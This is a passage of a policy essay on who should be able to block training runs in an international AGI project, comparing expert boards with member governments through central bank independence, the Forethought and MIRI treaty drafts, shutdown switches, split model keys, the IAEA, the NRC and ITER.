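Setting a stricter target is an alternative to choosing people by temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, in the simplest version of the model, a central banker with ordinary preferences and a stricter inflation target does better than Rogoff's conservative one, because the former still responds properly to shocks. The members of a joint project could likewise appoint people with ordinary attitudes to risk and give them a risk limit of one in 2,000. But nobody can measure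 the risk of a training run well enough to enforce such a limit, whereas a central bank can measure inflation every month. Board members' temperament therefore matters more in AI than in monetary policy.

### Agents and trustees

A board can restrain its member governments only if it does not take instructions from them. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, distinguishes between agents and trustees, to whom governments delegate in different ways. Governments choose agents, such as diplomats, for their loyalty and expect them to follow instructions. They choose trustees, such as judges, for their reputation or professional standards, and trustees use their own judgement on behalf of someone other than the governments that appointed them. Alter takes the distinction partly from Majone (2001), who argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* that an agent bound to follow a politician's directions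 cannot make that politician's promises more believable.

Whether the board is an agent or a trustee affects what counts as misconduct. The council has grounds to complain about an agent board whenever the board refuses a run the council wanted, but it can complain about a trustee board only if the board exceeds its powers or decides for reasons unrelated to safety.

Alter argues that threats to dismiss trustees or cut their budgets are fairly ineffective. A government that wants to punish trustees must first persuade the other governments. Trustees may accept punishment rather than lose their professional reputation, and the public may take their side. Her evidence comes from international courts, of which she counted 26, up from seven in 1985. An AI safety board would start in a weaker position than a court. Lawyers can tell when a ruling departs from existing law, but AI safety has few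 settled standards by which outsiders could recognise a bad decision.

Governments are also less willing to give up control than the theory implies. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union law that gave powers to the European Commission. He generally found more restrictions where governments had delegated to make a promise credible than where they had only wanted to save themselves work, although one would expect fewer. Drafters can therefore expect even governments that praise a board's independence to ask for conditions on it.

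### The case for governments

Deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and Majone, who favours independent agencies, thinks politicians should make it. He argues that an agency should have a narrow task, and that when its decisions seriously affect other things people care about, only elected policymakers should settle the conflict. Refusing a training run could delay a medicine or make a country lose its lead. One reply is to divide the work as suggested earlier, with the members setting the limit and the board applying it.

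Majone later gave a reason to doubt that this division is clean. In remarks recorded by the European Commission, he pointed out that scientists make many discretionary choices when they assess a risk, and that these choices largely determine what follows. The Commission lacked the expertise to check them, so if something went wrong, nobody could say who was responsible. He preferred to have the head of the agency answer for the whole process. In AI, an estimate can easily change tenfold depending on which dangerous abilities are tested for and how hard the testers try to elicit them. If the members keep the right to set the limit, they should at least require the board to list these choices and say how different ones would have changed its estimate.

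Experts also disagree about AI far more than economists disagree about inflation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that led to today's AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, while LeCun considers such fears greatly exaggerated. A board of people like Hinton and a board of people like LeCun could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. The governments would then have made the decision when they chose the board, and it would be misleading to call it technical.

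Governments would face the same difficulty, because ministers have to choose their advisers from the same experts. Experts also disagree less on the questions a board would usually face. People who differ about the fate of humanity can still agree that a safety case fails to define severe harm, as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A mixed board that shared its dissents with the member governments would at least let them see how much a decision depended on who was on the board.

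Another argument for governments is that people who would suffer from an accident should have a say in whether to risk it. This supports the member states of a joint project less than it seems to, because an accident with worldwide effects would mostly harm people whose governments had no vote. The seven states in EFAI have about 270 million inhabitants, or some 3 per cent of the world's population. A board does not represent everyone else either, but its charter can tell it to give harm to them the same weight as harm to people in the member states. Voters at home may not let a minister do that. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a project run by the United States alone would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from influence. He would rather let people everywhere buy shares in AI companies, but concedes that this gives the poor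 very little influence.

The argument about power is harder to answer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began to improve itself very fast, the first project to build AGI might gain so large an advantage that whoever governed the project would in practice govern the world. Forethought therefore wants several democratic governments in charge, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. Experts who decided which uses of the AGI could go ahead would share that power, and voters could not remove them. Majone quotes an American critic of independent commissions who complained in 1955 of "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people".

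A board that can only refuse is much less dangerous than one that can direct the model. It could still use refusals to bargain, for example by holding up a run until the council changed a policy unrelated to safety. Majone considers a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective safeguard, because courts, other experts and the public can then examine them. The charter could require the board to justify each refusal on safety grounds and let a tribunal strike down any that rest on other grounds. Some reasons would have to stay secret, which weakens the safeguard, but the member states could still read them. The charter should also keep the board from deciding whom the model obeys.

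Governments may also ignore a body that they do not control. When Rogoff tried to publish his model, referees objected that an independent central bank was only a veil, which the government could remove whenever it liked. He recounts this in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), and replies that removing the veil takes time and trouble, which may be enough to make the independence real. But Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence* also quotes him as saying that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking". Alter finds that states seldom abolish a trustee whose decisions they dislike, and more often give new tasks to someone else. Members of a joint project could similarly move the most contentious runs to a national laboratory, where the board has no authority.

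A council of governments could have the same problem, since a host state willing to defy the board may also be willing to defy the other members. A hardware mechanism that Bostrom mentions might help in both cases. It would let a set number of keyholders disable critical AI hardware remotely. If the board held one of the keys, a government that wanted to ignore its refusal would have to consider which other keyholders might join the board in disabling the hardware. The board would still need support from some of the members. Bostrom stresses that any arrangement has to keep the support of powerful actors as the stakes rise.

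### The evidence from central banks

Central banks are the most thoroughly studied case of governments limiting their own power. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) studied sixteen mostly rich countries. They combined two existing scores of each central bank's independence and compared the result with the country's economic record. Their inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Mankiw's textbook chart *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or that it made growth and unemployment steadier. They did not find the larger swings in employment that Rogoff's model predicts under independent central banks.

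With only sixteen countries, one or two exceptions can change the result. Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, argued that the pattern was not statistically robust and that the records of Japan and the United States contradicted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that researchers have to use judgement to turn legal wording into numbers. Some of the data also come from the years of fixed exchange rates, when central banks behaved differently.

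The most important criticism concerns causation. The Congressional Research Service notes that independence may be only the immediate reason for low inflation. A public that hates inflation may demand both an independent central bank and stable prices, and might have got stable prices anyway. Causation may also run in reverse, since a government that has already brought inflation down gives up little by making its central bank independent. Greater independence has tended to come before inflation fell in advanced economies, but soon afterwards in emerging and developing economies.

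Later researchers have far more data. Romelli (2025) describes an index that scores central bank laws in 155 countries on 42 questions from 1923 to 2023. More than 370 reforms changed the degree of independence in that period, so researchers can compare a country before and after a reform, rather than comparing different countries. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that greater independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run.

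The European Central Bank (ECB) has also tried to separate cause from correlation. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports the ECB's estimate that a typical reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility, measured by how closely inflation matched the official target, by 6 per cent after ten years. The ECB describes the effect as causal, but governments do not choose the dates of reforms at random, and a change in public opinion could have caused both the reform and the improvement. The ECB also has an interest in the answer because it is an independent central bank.

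*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026) may be more useful to people designing a board, because it looks at individual governors. It examines 132 changes of central bank governor and finds that long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor was both a political appointment and unorthodox. Public confidence can depend on who holds the office even when the law stays the same.

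The evidence makes it likely that central bank independence lowers inflation somewhat over a period of years. Governments seem to agree. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, report 35 reforms after 2016 that increased independence and seven that reduced it.

Much less of this applies to rare catastrophes. Inflation figures appear every month, so people soon find out if a central bank is doing its job badly, whereas a safety board could be useless for twenty years without anyone noticing. Suppose a board cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A researcher would need about 2,300 years of projects with a board and 2,300 without one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No one will ever have that evidence, so drafters have to judge a board by the quality of its work on individual cases.

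A central bank also sets its own interest rate, while a safety board needs other people to carry out its orders. A central bank can usually correct a mistake within months. Independent central banks do not appear to have reduced jobs or growth, but this does not show how much would be lost by refusing training runs. Central banks have also struggled most with rare events. Rogoff argues that they were slow to set aside their usual rules in the 2008 financial crisis, which made the recession deeper and longer. He favours an escape clause for extreme shocks, an idea that Susanne Lohmann and others had already developed. A safety board might be similarly slow to recognise that an unusual situation called for something other than its usual caution.

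### When both must consent

Since each side has good arguments, a charter could require the consent of both. Suppose that an expert board would pass 10 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10 per cent of safe ones. The member states, with less expertise and more reason to hurry, would pass 30 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 20 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share of dangerous runs that pass both is

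0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03,

or 3 per cent. A safe run proceeds only if both approve it, which happens in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent of cases, so 28 per cent of safe runs are stopped. For 1,000 proposed runs of which 100 are dangerous, this gives:

| Who must consent | Dangerous runs that proceed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 10 | 90 |
| The member states | 30 | 180 |
| Both | 3 | 252 |

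The value of double consent depends on which arrangement it replaces. If the member states already decide, adding the board stops 27 more dangerous runs and 72 more safe ones, or fewer than three safe runs for each dangerous one. If the board already decides, adding the member states stops 7 more dangerous runs and 162 more safe ones, or about 23 safe runs for each dangerous one. On these figures, governments that now decide alone should be quick to add a board, but a project with a good board needs a stronger reason to add a council vote.

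That reason could be the size of the possible harm, as it was for requiring a fourth vote on a board of five. The share of runs that are dangerous also matters. If only one run in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the member states stops about 2,600 safe runs for each dangerous one. A charter could therefore let the board decide alone on ordinary runs, but also require the council's consent for the largest runs or for giving away copies of a model.

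The 3 per cent figure also assumes that the board and the member states make mistakes independently. If 5 per cent of dangerous runs look safe to everyone, and the overall error rates stay the same, about 6 per cent pass both. If the member states miss every danger that the board misses, 10 per cent pass, the same as with the board alone, and the project still loses 28 per cent of its safe runs. This could easily happen if ministers read only the board's report before voting. Ministers add protection only when they know something the board does not, for example because an intelligence service has warned them that spies have got into the data centre.

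Each side may also take less care because the other exists. If the board began to pass 20 per cent of dangerous runs and the member states 50 per cent, 10 per cent would get through both, and requiring two consents would be no safer than relying on a single board that passed 10 per cent. To discourage this, the charter could require the board and the council each to record a decision before learning the other's.

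Double consent requires both the board and the governments to approve a run. This keeps the main benefit of a board, since governments in a hurry cannot set caution aside without its approval. It also lets the governments stop a run that the board considers safe but their citizens would not accept. It does not help them when they think the board is wrong to refuse.

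## Giving the block to member governments

Governments that worry about a board wrongly refusing permission can keep the final decision for themselves. Two detailed drafts do this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", with a draft treaty in an appendix. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to do so safely. It would put a technical body under a council of the United States and China. The voting rules in both drafts are exact enough to work out who could block which decisions.

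### Who votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. All nine would promise to keep frontier training inside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought hopes this would put the project so far ahead that it could pause for months at critical points.

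A country's votes would depend on its equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that refrain from training frontier models themselves would share another 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but the companies would get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which company to hire, what limits to put on a model's values, and any change to the treaty.

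The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48 per cent of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block them, because six founders must be in favour. New Zealand counts as much as the United States towards those six, so the United States would always need the support of five other founders.

The voting threshold can be even harder to meet. The founders, including the United States, together hold 67 per cent of the vote, a third of a point more than the two-thirds they need. The eight smaller founders hold an average of 1.9 per cent each, so if one of them refused, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent and would need support from non-founding countries.

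That changes if companies buy the whole 23 per cent. Only 77 of every 100 shares would then carry votes, and if the project recalculated voting power on that basis, the United States would hold

52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent,

which is more than two-thirds. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent, if unsold shares carry no votes either. Other countries could bring the Americans back below two-thirds by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points.

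The 10 per cent for countries that only refrain from training may not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case the founders might hold all the votes.

| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 67% |
| All except 23 points held by companies | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

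In the last two cases, the United States is restrained only by the requirement that enough founders agree. The draft treaty omits that requirement and needs only two-thirds of the votes. If governments signed this draft and companies bought the available shares, the United States could deploy models and amend the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight, because the main text presents the founders' agreement as a limit on American power. Even if it were corrected, relying on a single clause to restrain the United States would be risky. Intelsat's original rule, which required a fixed share of votes from members other than the United States, would be a useful second safeguard because it would still bind the Americans if companies bought all the available shares.

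### Training runs as ordinary decisions

Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one with its simple majority. The draft restrains training through a "responsible scaling policy", which the members would adopt by two-thirds of the votes. AI companies use such policies to set out the tests and safeguards they will require as their models become more capable. The members could adopt a strict policy, such as one requiring a safety case before every larger run. But if deciding whether a particular run meets the policy is an ordinary decision, the United States could make that decision alone.

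The United States' partners could complain that it had broken the policy, but enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision that requires a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. The two-thirds rule favours caution about new steps, such as a deployment, but it also makes it harder to stop something a member is already doing.

The same gap affects training outside the project. A member needs the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and the draft does not list this approval as a major decision either. The American majority could therefore license an American company and turn down a German one.

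Forethought divides decisions this way because its greatest fear about governance is that one country will control superintelligence, which could happen through a deployment, a release of weights or a model loyal to one government. It accepts an American majority on everything else because it doubts that the United States would join without one, and because decisions would be faster. Members more worried about an accident would need a different list of major decisions. It could include every run at a new level of computation and every restart after a safety pause, so that any four founders could stop either. The United States might not accept this, because partners with less than a tenth of the equity could then hold up a project it was mostly paying for.

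The draft treaty defines safe models as ones that have been "extensively tested and evaluated", but it gives nobody with technical knowledge a formal say in whether a model is safe. The only expert committee it mentions would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. That decision would have legal consequences because the treaty is an interim one, which members must replace within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

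### Shutdown switches

The plan also gives the smaller founders some physical control. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to a shutdown switch in every data centre. Forethought wants the switches mainly in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists.

The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, each founder would be able to stop the project's work by itself, which the voting rules do not allow. Under those rules, New Zealand needs the support of three other founders to stop a deployment and cannot stop a training run at all. With a switch, its prime minister could stop both within minutes. The formal votes would then matter only when no founder objected strongly enough to shut the computers down. A government could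 also threaten to use its switch unless it got something unrelated to safety, such as a larger share of the profits.

The members could instead require several leaders to act together. Suppose that each founder has a 5 per cent chance each year of wanting a shutdown for no good reason, and a 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger in time. If they judge independently, the number of leaders required has these effects:

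| Leaders needed | Needless shutdown in a given year | Shutdown when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 75% |

Requiring a second leader to agree to a shutdown prevents about four in five needless shutdowns and weakens protection very little. Real governments would not judge independently, since they may share blind spots and a trade war might turn several of them against the United States at once. Even so, requiring two or three leaders to agree seems a better starting point than requiring only one.

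The switch's design also matters. If it only cuts the power, the host state can turn the power back on. If it destroys the chips, leaders will hesitate to use it on suspicion alone. A third design would build an approval rule into the hardware, so that the chips stop working unless enough founders keep renewing a digital permission. A host state could not defeat this by cutting the data centre's outside connections.

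However, the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that physically holds them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good remote controls of this general kind would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. The estimate assumes an opponent that cheats secretly and fears getting caught. A government that had openly seized a data centre would not have that fear, so the switches would need to be even stronger.

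The United States might well refuse to have any switches. A milder version of the plan would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy 15 of every 67 chips, or 22 per cent. The remaining chips could finish a three-month run in just under four months, so the smaller founders could delay it but not block it.

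### Splitting the weights

Forethought would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, if this proves technically feasible, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. One way to do this is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is just a very large number. It would then choose five other numbers at random and use them to define a curve that has the key as its value at *x* = 0:

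f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and so find the key. With only five points, there is a curve through them for every possible key, so five founders who pool their points learn nothing about which key is right. (In practice the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

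Any four founders could therefore keep a model locked, just as any four could vote down its deployment. But the United States would lose its veto. It would hold one point out of nine, so six of its partners could unlock the model without it and run it on the computers outside America, although the treaty would forbid this. The project could restore the American veto by splitting the key into two parts, giving one to the United States and dividing the other among the eight partners so that any five could reconstruct it.

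Splitting the weights protects a stored model much better than one in use. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and training changes them at every step, far too often for nine governments to approve each new version. Unless special hardware keeps the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chips, soldiers who took over a working data centre could copy them. The method can therefore stop someone from moving or restarting a finished model, but not from training a new one.

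If the United States seized the half of the computers on its territory and its partners used the switches in time, it would have idle or ruined machines and models that it could not unlock. If the partners acted too late, it could go on training at about half the speed. The partners could still refuse to sell it new chips or chipmaking machines, and Forethought chose some of the founders for this kind of power, but the chips already in place would work for years. The switches and keys might make a seizure less attractive, but they would work only if the partners noticed a seizure quickly and were willing to act against an ally.

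### When a veto lifts a restriction

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. They do not propose a joint project, but they suggest that creating a cautious, globally monitored one could be among the conditions for ending the ban. The draft is relevant here because it puts technical experts under governments, much as a joint project might.

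The technical body would list the permitted training methods, monitor training runs, and pause any that showed worrying abilities. It could also change the limits on computation. The council would appoint the technical body's head for four years and could recall the head at any time. The council would make decisions by consensus. The United States and China could each veto any decision of the technical body, though its head could impose urgent new limits for thirty days.

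In a joint project, a veto usually stops work, because members vote on whether to start a run or release a model. But many of this technical body's decisions would be restrictions, and vetoing a restriction would allow work to continue. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years despite the ban on research, a run at the limit would produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much computation. The technical body might respond by cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to about 10²³. Either the United States or China could veto the cut, leaving the old limit in place.

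| Proposed step | What happens if the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|
| Start a run that needs approval | The run does not start |
| Raise the limit on training | The stricter limit remains |
| Lower the limit on training | The looser limit remains |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | The run continues |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Nobody inspects it |

The protection in the first row comes from a separate rule, which requires inspectors from both countries to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse. The last row is the most worrying, because each of the two countries could prevent an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues took the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governments on the executive council vote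 against it within twelve hours.

Whether a larger council is more cautious also depends on what its members can veto. Suppose each member has a 20 per cent chance of vetoing any new restriction, independently of the others. A restriction would survive 64 per cent of the time on a council of two, but only 33 per cent on a council of five. If members vetoed new training runs instead, enlarging the council would make it harder to start a run. A country that asks for a veto on safety grounds should therefore specify which decisions the veto would cover.

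Scher and colleagues think that no agreement can work without the two powers and that neither will join against its own interests, so they give both a veto. They also argue that requiring consensus for amendments protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. The requirement does protect the text, but a government under such pressure could weaken the agreement without amending it, by vetoing each new restriction while AI went on improving.

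The members of a joint project could let one or a few governments block a new run, a release or a looser limit, and require many more to end a pause or cancel an inspection. This would not settle every case, because members may disagree about whether releasing or withholding a model is more cautious when it helps both attackers and defenders find security flaws. The charter should therefore set a default outcome for each kind of decision in case the members cannot agree.

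If everything else fails, the draft allows members to use force. A member with credible evidence that someone is about to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers without asking the council first. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could presumably block a finding against itself.

### Inspectors, governors and the Security Council

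At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), experts have long reported to governments. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its director general reports what they find. A Board of Governors from 35 countries then judges whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency. The board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. An IAEA board resolution (2026) describes the agency's role as verification and "objective technical reporting".

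Iran has tested each stage of this process. On 31 May 2025 the agency sent its members a damning report on nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites in Iran. On 12 June the board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation. According to MyJoyOnline, 19 countries voted in favour, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Under the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues propose for their council, China alone could have prevented the finding.

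Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in, though the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. The board needed a separate resolution to send the matter to the Security Council, according to the Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. It passed one on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Security Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported a general view that the referral was largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

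When the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, by contrast, the Council ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The inspectors, the board and the Council had the same roles both times, but in 2006 the permanent members were willing to act. Good technical reporting can help governments reach agreement, but it does not remove the need for it.

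The attacks had mixed success even at stopping enrichment. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working. But in November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the damage made safe access impossible, while Iran's president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

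Scher and colleagues cite these strikes as a precedent for using force against dangerous AI development. But while the strikes damaged the plants, they also left inspectors unable to track the uranium. A trained model would be even easier to lose track of, because a government that expected an attack on a data centre could copy the weights onto a few hard drives and take them elsewhere.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the IAEA as strong at holding countries to account but weak at correcting their behavior, partly because it depends on the Security Council. These are one person's ratings, but the record on Iran fits them. Rost also doubts that the agency is a good model for AI. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, whereas a test can reveal that an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove it lacks one. This is a strong objection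 to relying on inspectors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against Scher and colleagues, whose inspectors would mostly check chips, training code and the amount of computation.

The agency's process is also much too slow for a joint AI project. Fifteen months is longer than a large training run takes, and the process doesn't require a country to stop the disputed work in the meantime. The members of a joint project could avoid this problem because they control its computers. Their charter could require a run to be suspended as soon as the project's inspectors issue an adverse report, and to stay suspended until the council votes to resume it. The governments would still make the final decision, but the run would not continue while they disagreed.

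## What nuclear and aviation regulators can stop

The IAEA's inspectors can report a country, but only national regulators can shut anything down. People who want an expert board for AI often point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, or to the authorities that ground unsafe aircraft. These bodies mostly use their power on private companies, whereas a joint AI project would belong to governments. A closer precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in the south of France. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let them assemble the reactor's core.

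### Licensing a reactor in the United States

American law forbids companies to build or run a power reactor without the NRC's permission. Five commissioners head the agency and decide by simple majority. The newest American power reactors, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, went through these steps:

1. In March 2008 the company applied for a licence to build and run the reactors, with a long analysis of how the design would behave in accidents.
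2. The NRC's staff checked that the application was complete, then questioned the company for about three years and wrote their own evaluations of its safety and environmental effects.
3. A standing committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the safety questions and published its advice.
4. Opponents could take their objections to a panel of judges, and the commissioners held a hearing of their own.
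5. In February 2012 the commissioners approved the licence by four votes to one. The chairman voted against it because he wanted a binding promise that the plant would apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident.
6. During construction, the company had to pass several hundred inspections and tests listed in the licence. The NRC confirmed in August 2022 that the first reactor had passed, and only then could the company load the fuel.

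Listing the tests in advance was a reform. Under the older procedure, which companies may still use, a company needs one permit to build and another to operate, so it can spend billions before it learns whether it may run the plant. A joint AI project could copy the reform by having the board approve pre-training together with a list of tests that the finished model must pass before staff use it. The builders would know what to expect, and the board could not quietly relax the tests once the money was spent. But engineers know what a finished reactor should do, whereas a model may have abilities nobody thought to test for, so the board would need the right to add tests.

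The NRC can also stop a reactor that is already running. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and its two reactors stayed off for about two years.

Regulators rarely refuse a licence outright. In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application to build a very small reactor because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. The NRC did not have to show that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo could apply again. Most applicants in this position keep answering questions or withdraw, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much the agency stops.

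The NRC's approval does not guarantee that a nuclear plant will operate. In 1989 it gave a full-power licence to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had cost about $6 billion, but the plant never operated commercially. New York's state government thought that people could not evacuate the area safely and had refused to take part in emergency planning. It agreed with the owner to close the plant.

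The comparison with a joint AI project is weakest where the government is the operator. The NRC does not license the navy's reactors or most of those that the Department of Energy runs for its own research. The navy and the department largely judge their own safety. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board modelled on the NRC for a government AI project, which is a kind of oversight that the United States does not generally require for its government reactors.

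### Keeping the regulator apart from the promoter

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress broke it up because critics thought that promoting nuclear power was corrupting the agency's regulation of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and research and promotion went to what later became the Department of Energy.

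Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) made this separation an international duty. Each country must give its regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention defines a regulator as a body legally authorised to grant licences, so an advisory committee would not count. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

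Countries can easily agree to keep their nuclear regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but this duty is hard to enforce. They review each other's reports every few years, and the convention sets no penalties. Japan was a party for years before the Fukushima accident, while its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In a joint AI project, the council of member states would be the promoter. A board that drew its staff and budget from the laboratory it oversaw would clearly fail the test in Article 8. A board that the council appointed and paid might pass if the members separated the two functions within their own governments, for example by having science ministries fund the laboratory and another department fund the board. Under the convention, the licence holder remains primarily responsible for safety. The director of an AI project should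 likewise not be able to blame an accident on the board's approval.

### How France stopped ITER

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the six other members pays 9.1 per cent, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). A council of the seven members directs the project and, if it cannot reach consensus, decides most questions by a vote weighted by contribution.

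On nuclear safety, however, the council has to follow French law. Article 14 of the treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires the project to observe the host state's rules on nuclear safety and licensing. The project's immunities as an international organisation do not lessen this duty. Any council decision on these matters also needs the agreement of Euratom, the atomic energy body that represents the European side. An amendment to the treaty takes effect only once every party has ratified it, so the other six parties could not remove Article 14 without Euratom's consent.

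In 2012 France authorised the project to build the plant. A year later the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set *hold points*, stages of construction that the project could not pass without ASN's approval. One applied to the welding of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. The vessel has nine sectors, and the project itself considered welding the first two together irreversible.

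On 1 February 2021 the project asked ASN to release this hold. ASN had a year to examine the file and refused a week before the deadline. Its refusal letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gave several reasons. The project expected more neutrons to hit the machine over its lifetime than the design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not prove that workers would be safe. It had not finished designing the shielding, and extra shielding would add weight to the concrete slab under the reactor, which had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The project's model of the building left out this separation, recent changes in weight, an extreme earthquake, and some combinations of heat and pressure. The first two sectors were also slightly the wrong shape, so nobody could guarantee that the planned welding would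 work.

ASN had let the project pour the slab in 2014 on condition that, before installing the heavy equipment, it prove the slab could carry the load. Nearly eight years later the design was still changing, so nobody knew the final load. A board that gives an AI project conditional approval could likewise face a finished model and an unmet condition. For each condition, the board should therefore name a step that the project cannot take until it has met the condition, as ASN did with the installation of the heavy equipment.

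ASN recommended a thorough design review, with outside contributions, before the project applied again with a complete new file. It also urged the project not to make any hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sectors.

The project played down the refusal in public. A month later, its head of safety and quality wrote that ASN had "requested some further clarifications" and that the assembly schedule was unaffected (Perrier, *Tokamak assembly hold point*, 2022). The project hoped to supply the main answers by mid-year. In May 2022 it lowered the first sector into the reactor pit, which required no welding.

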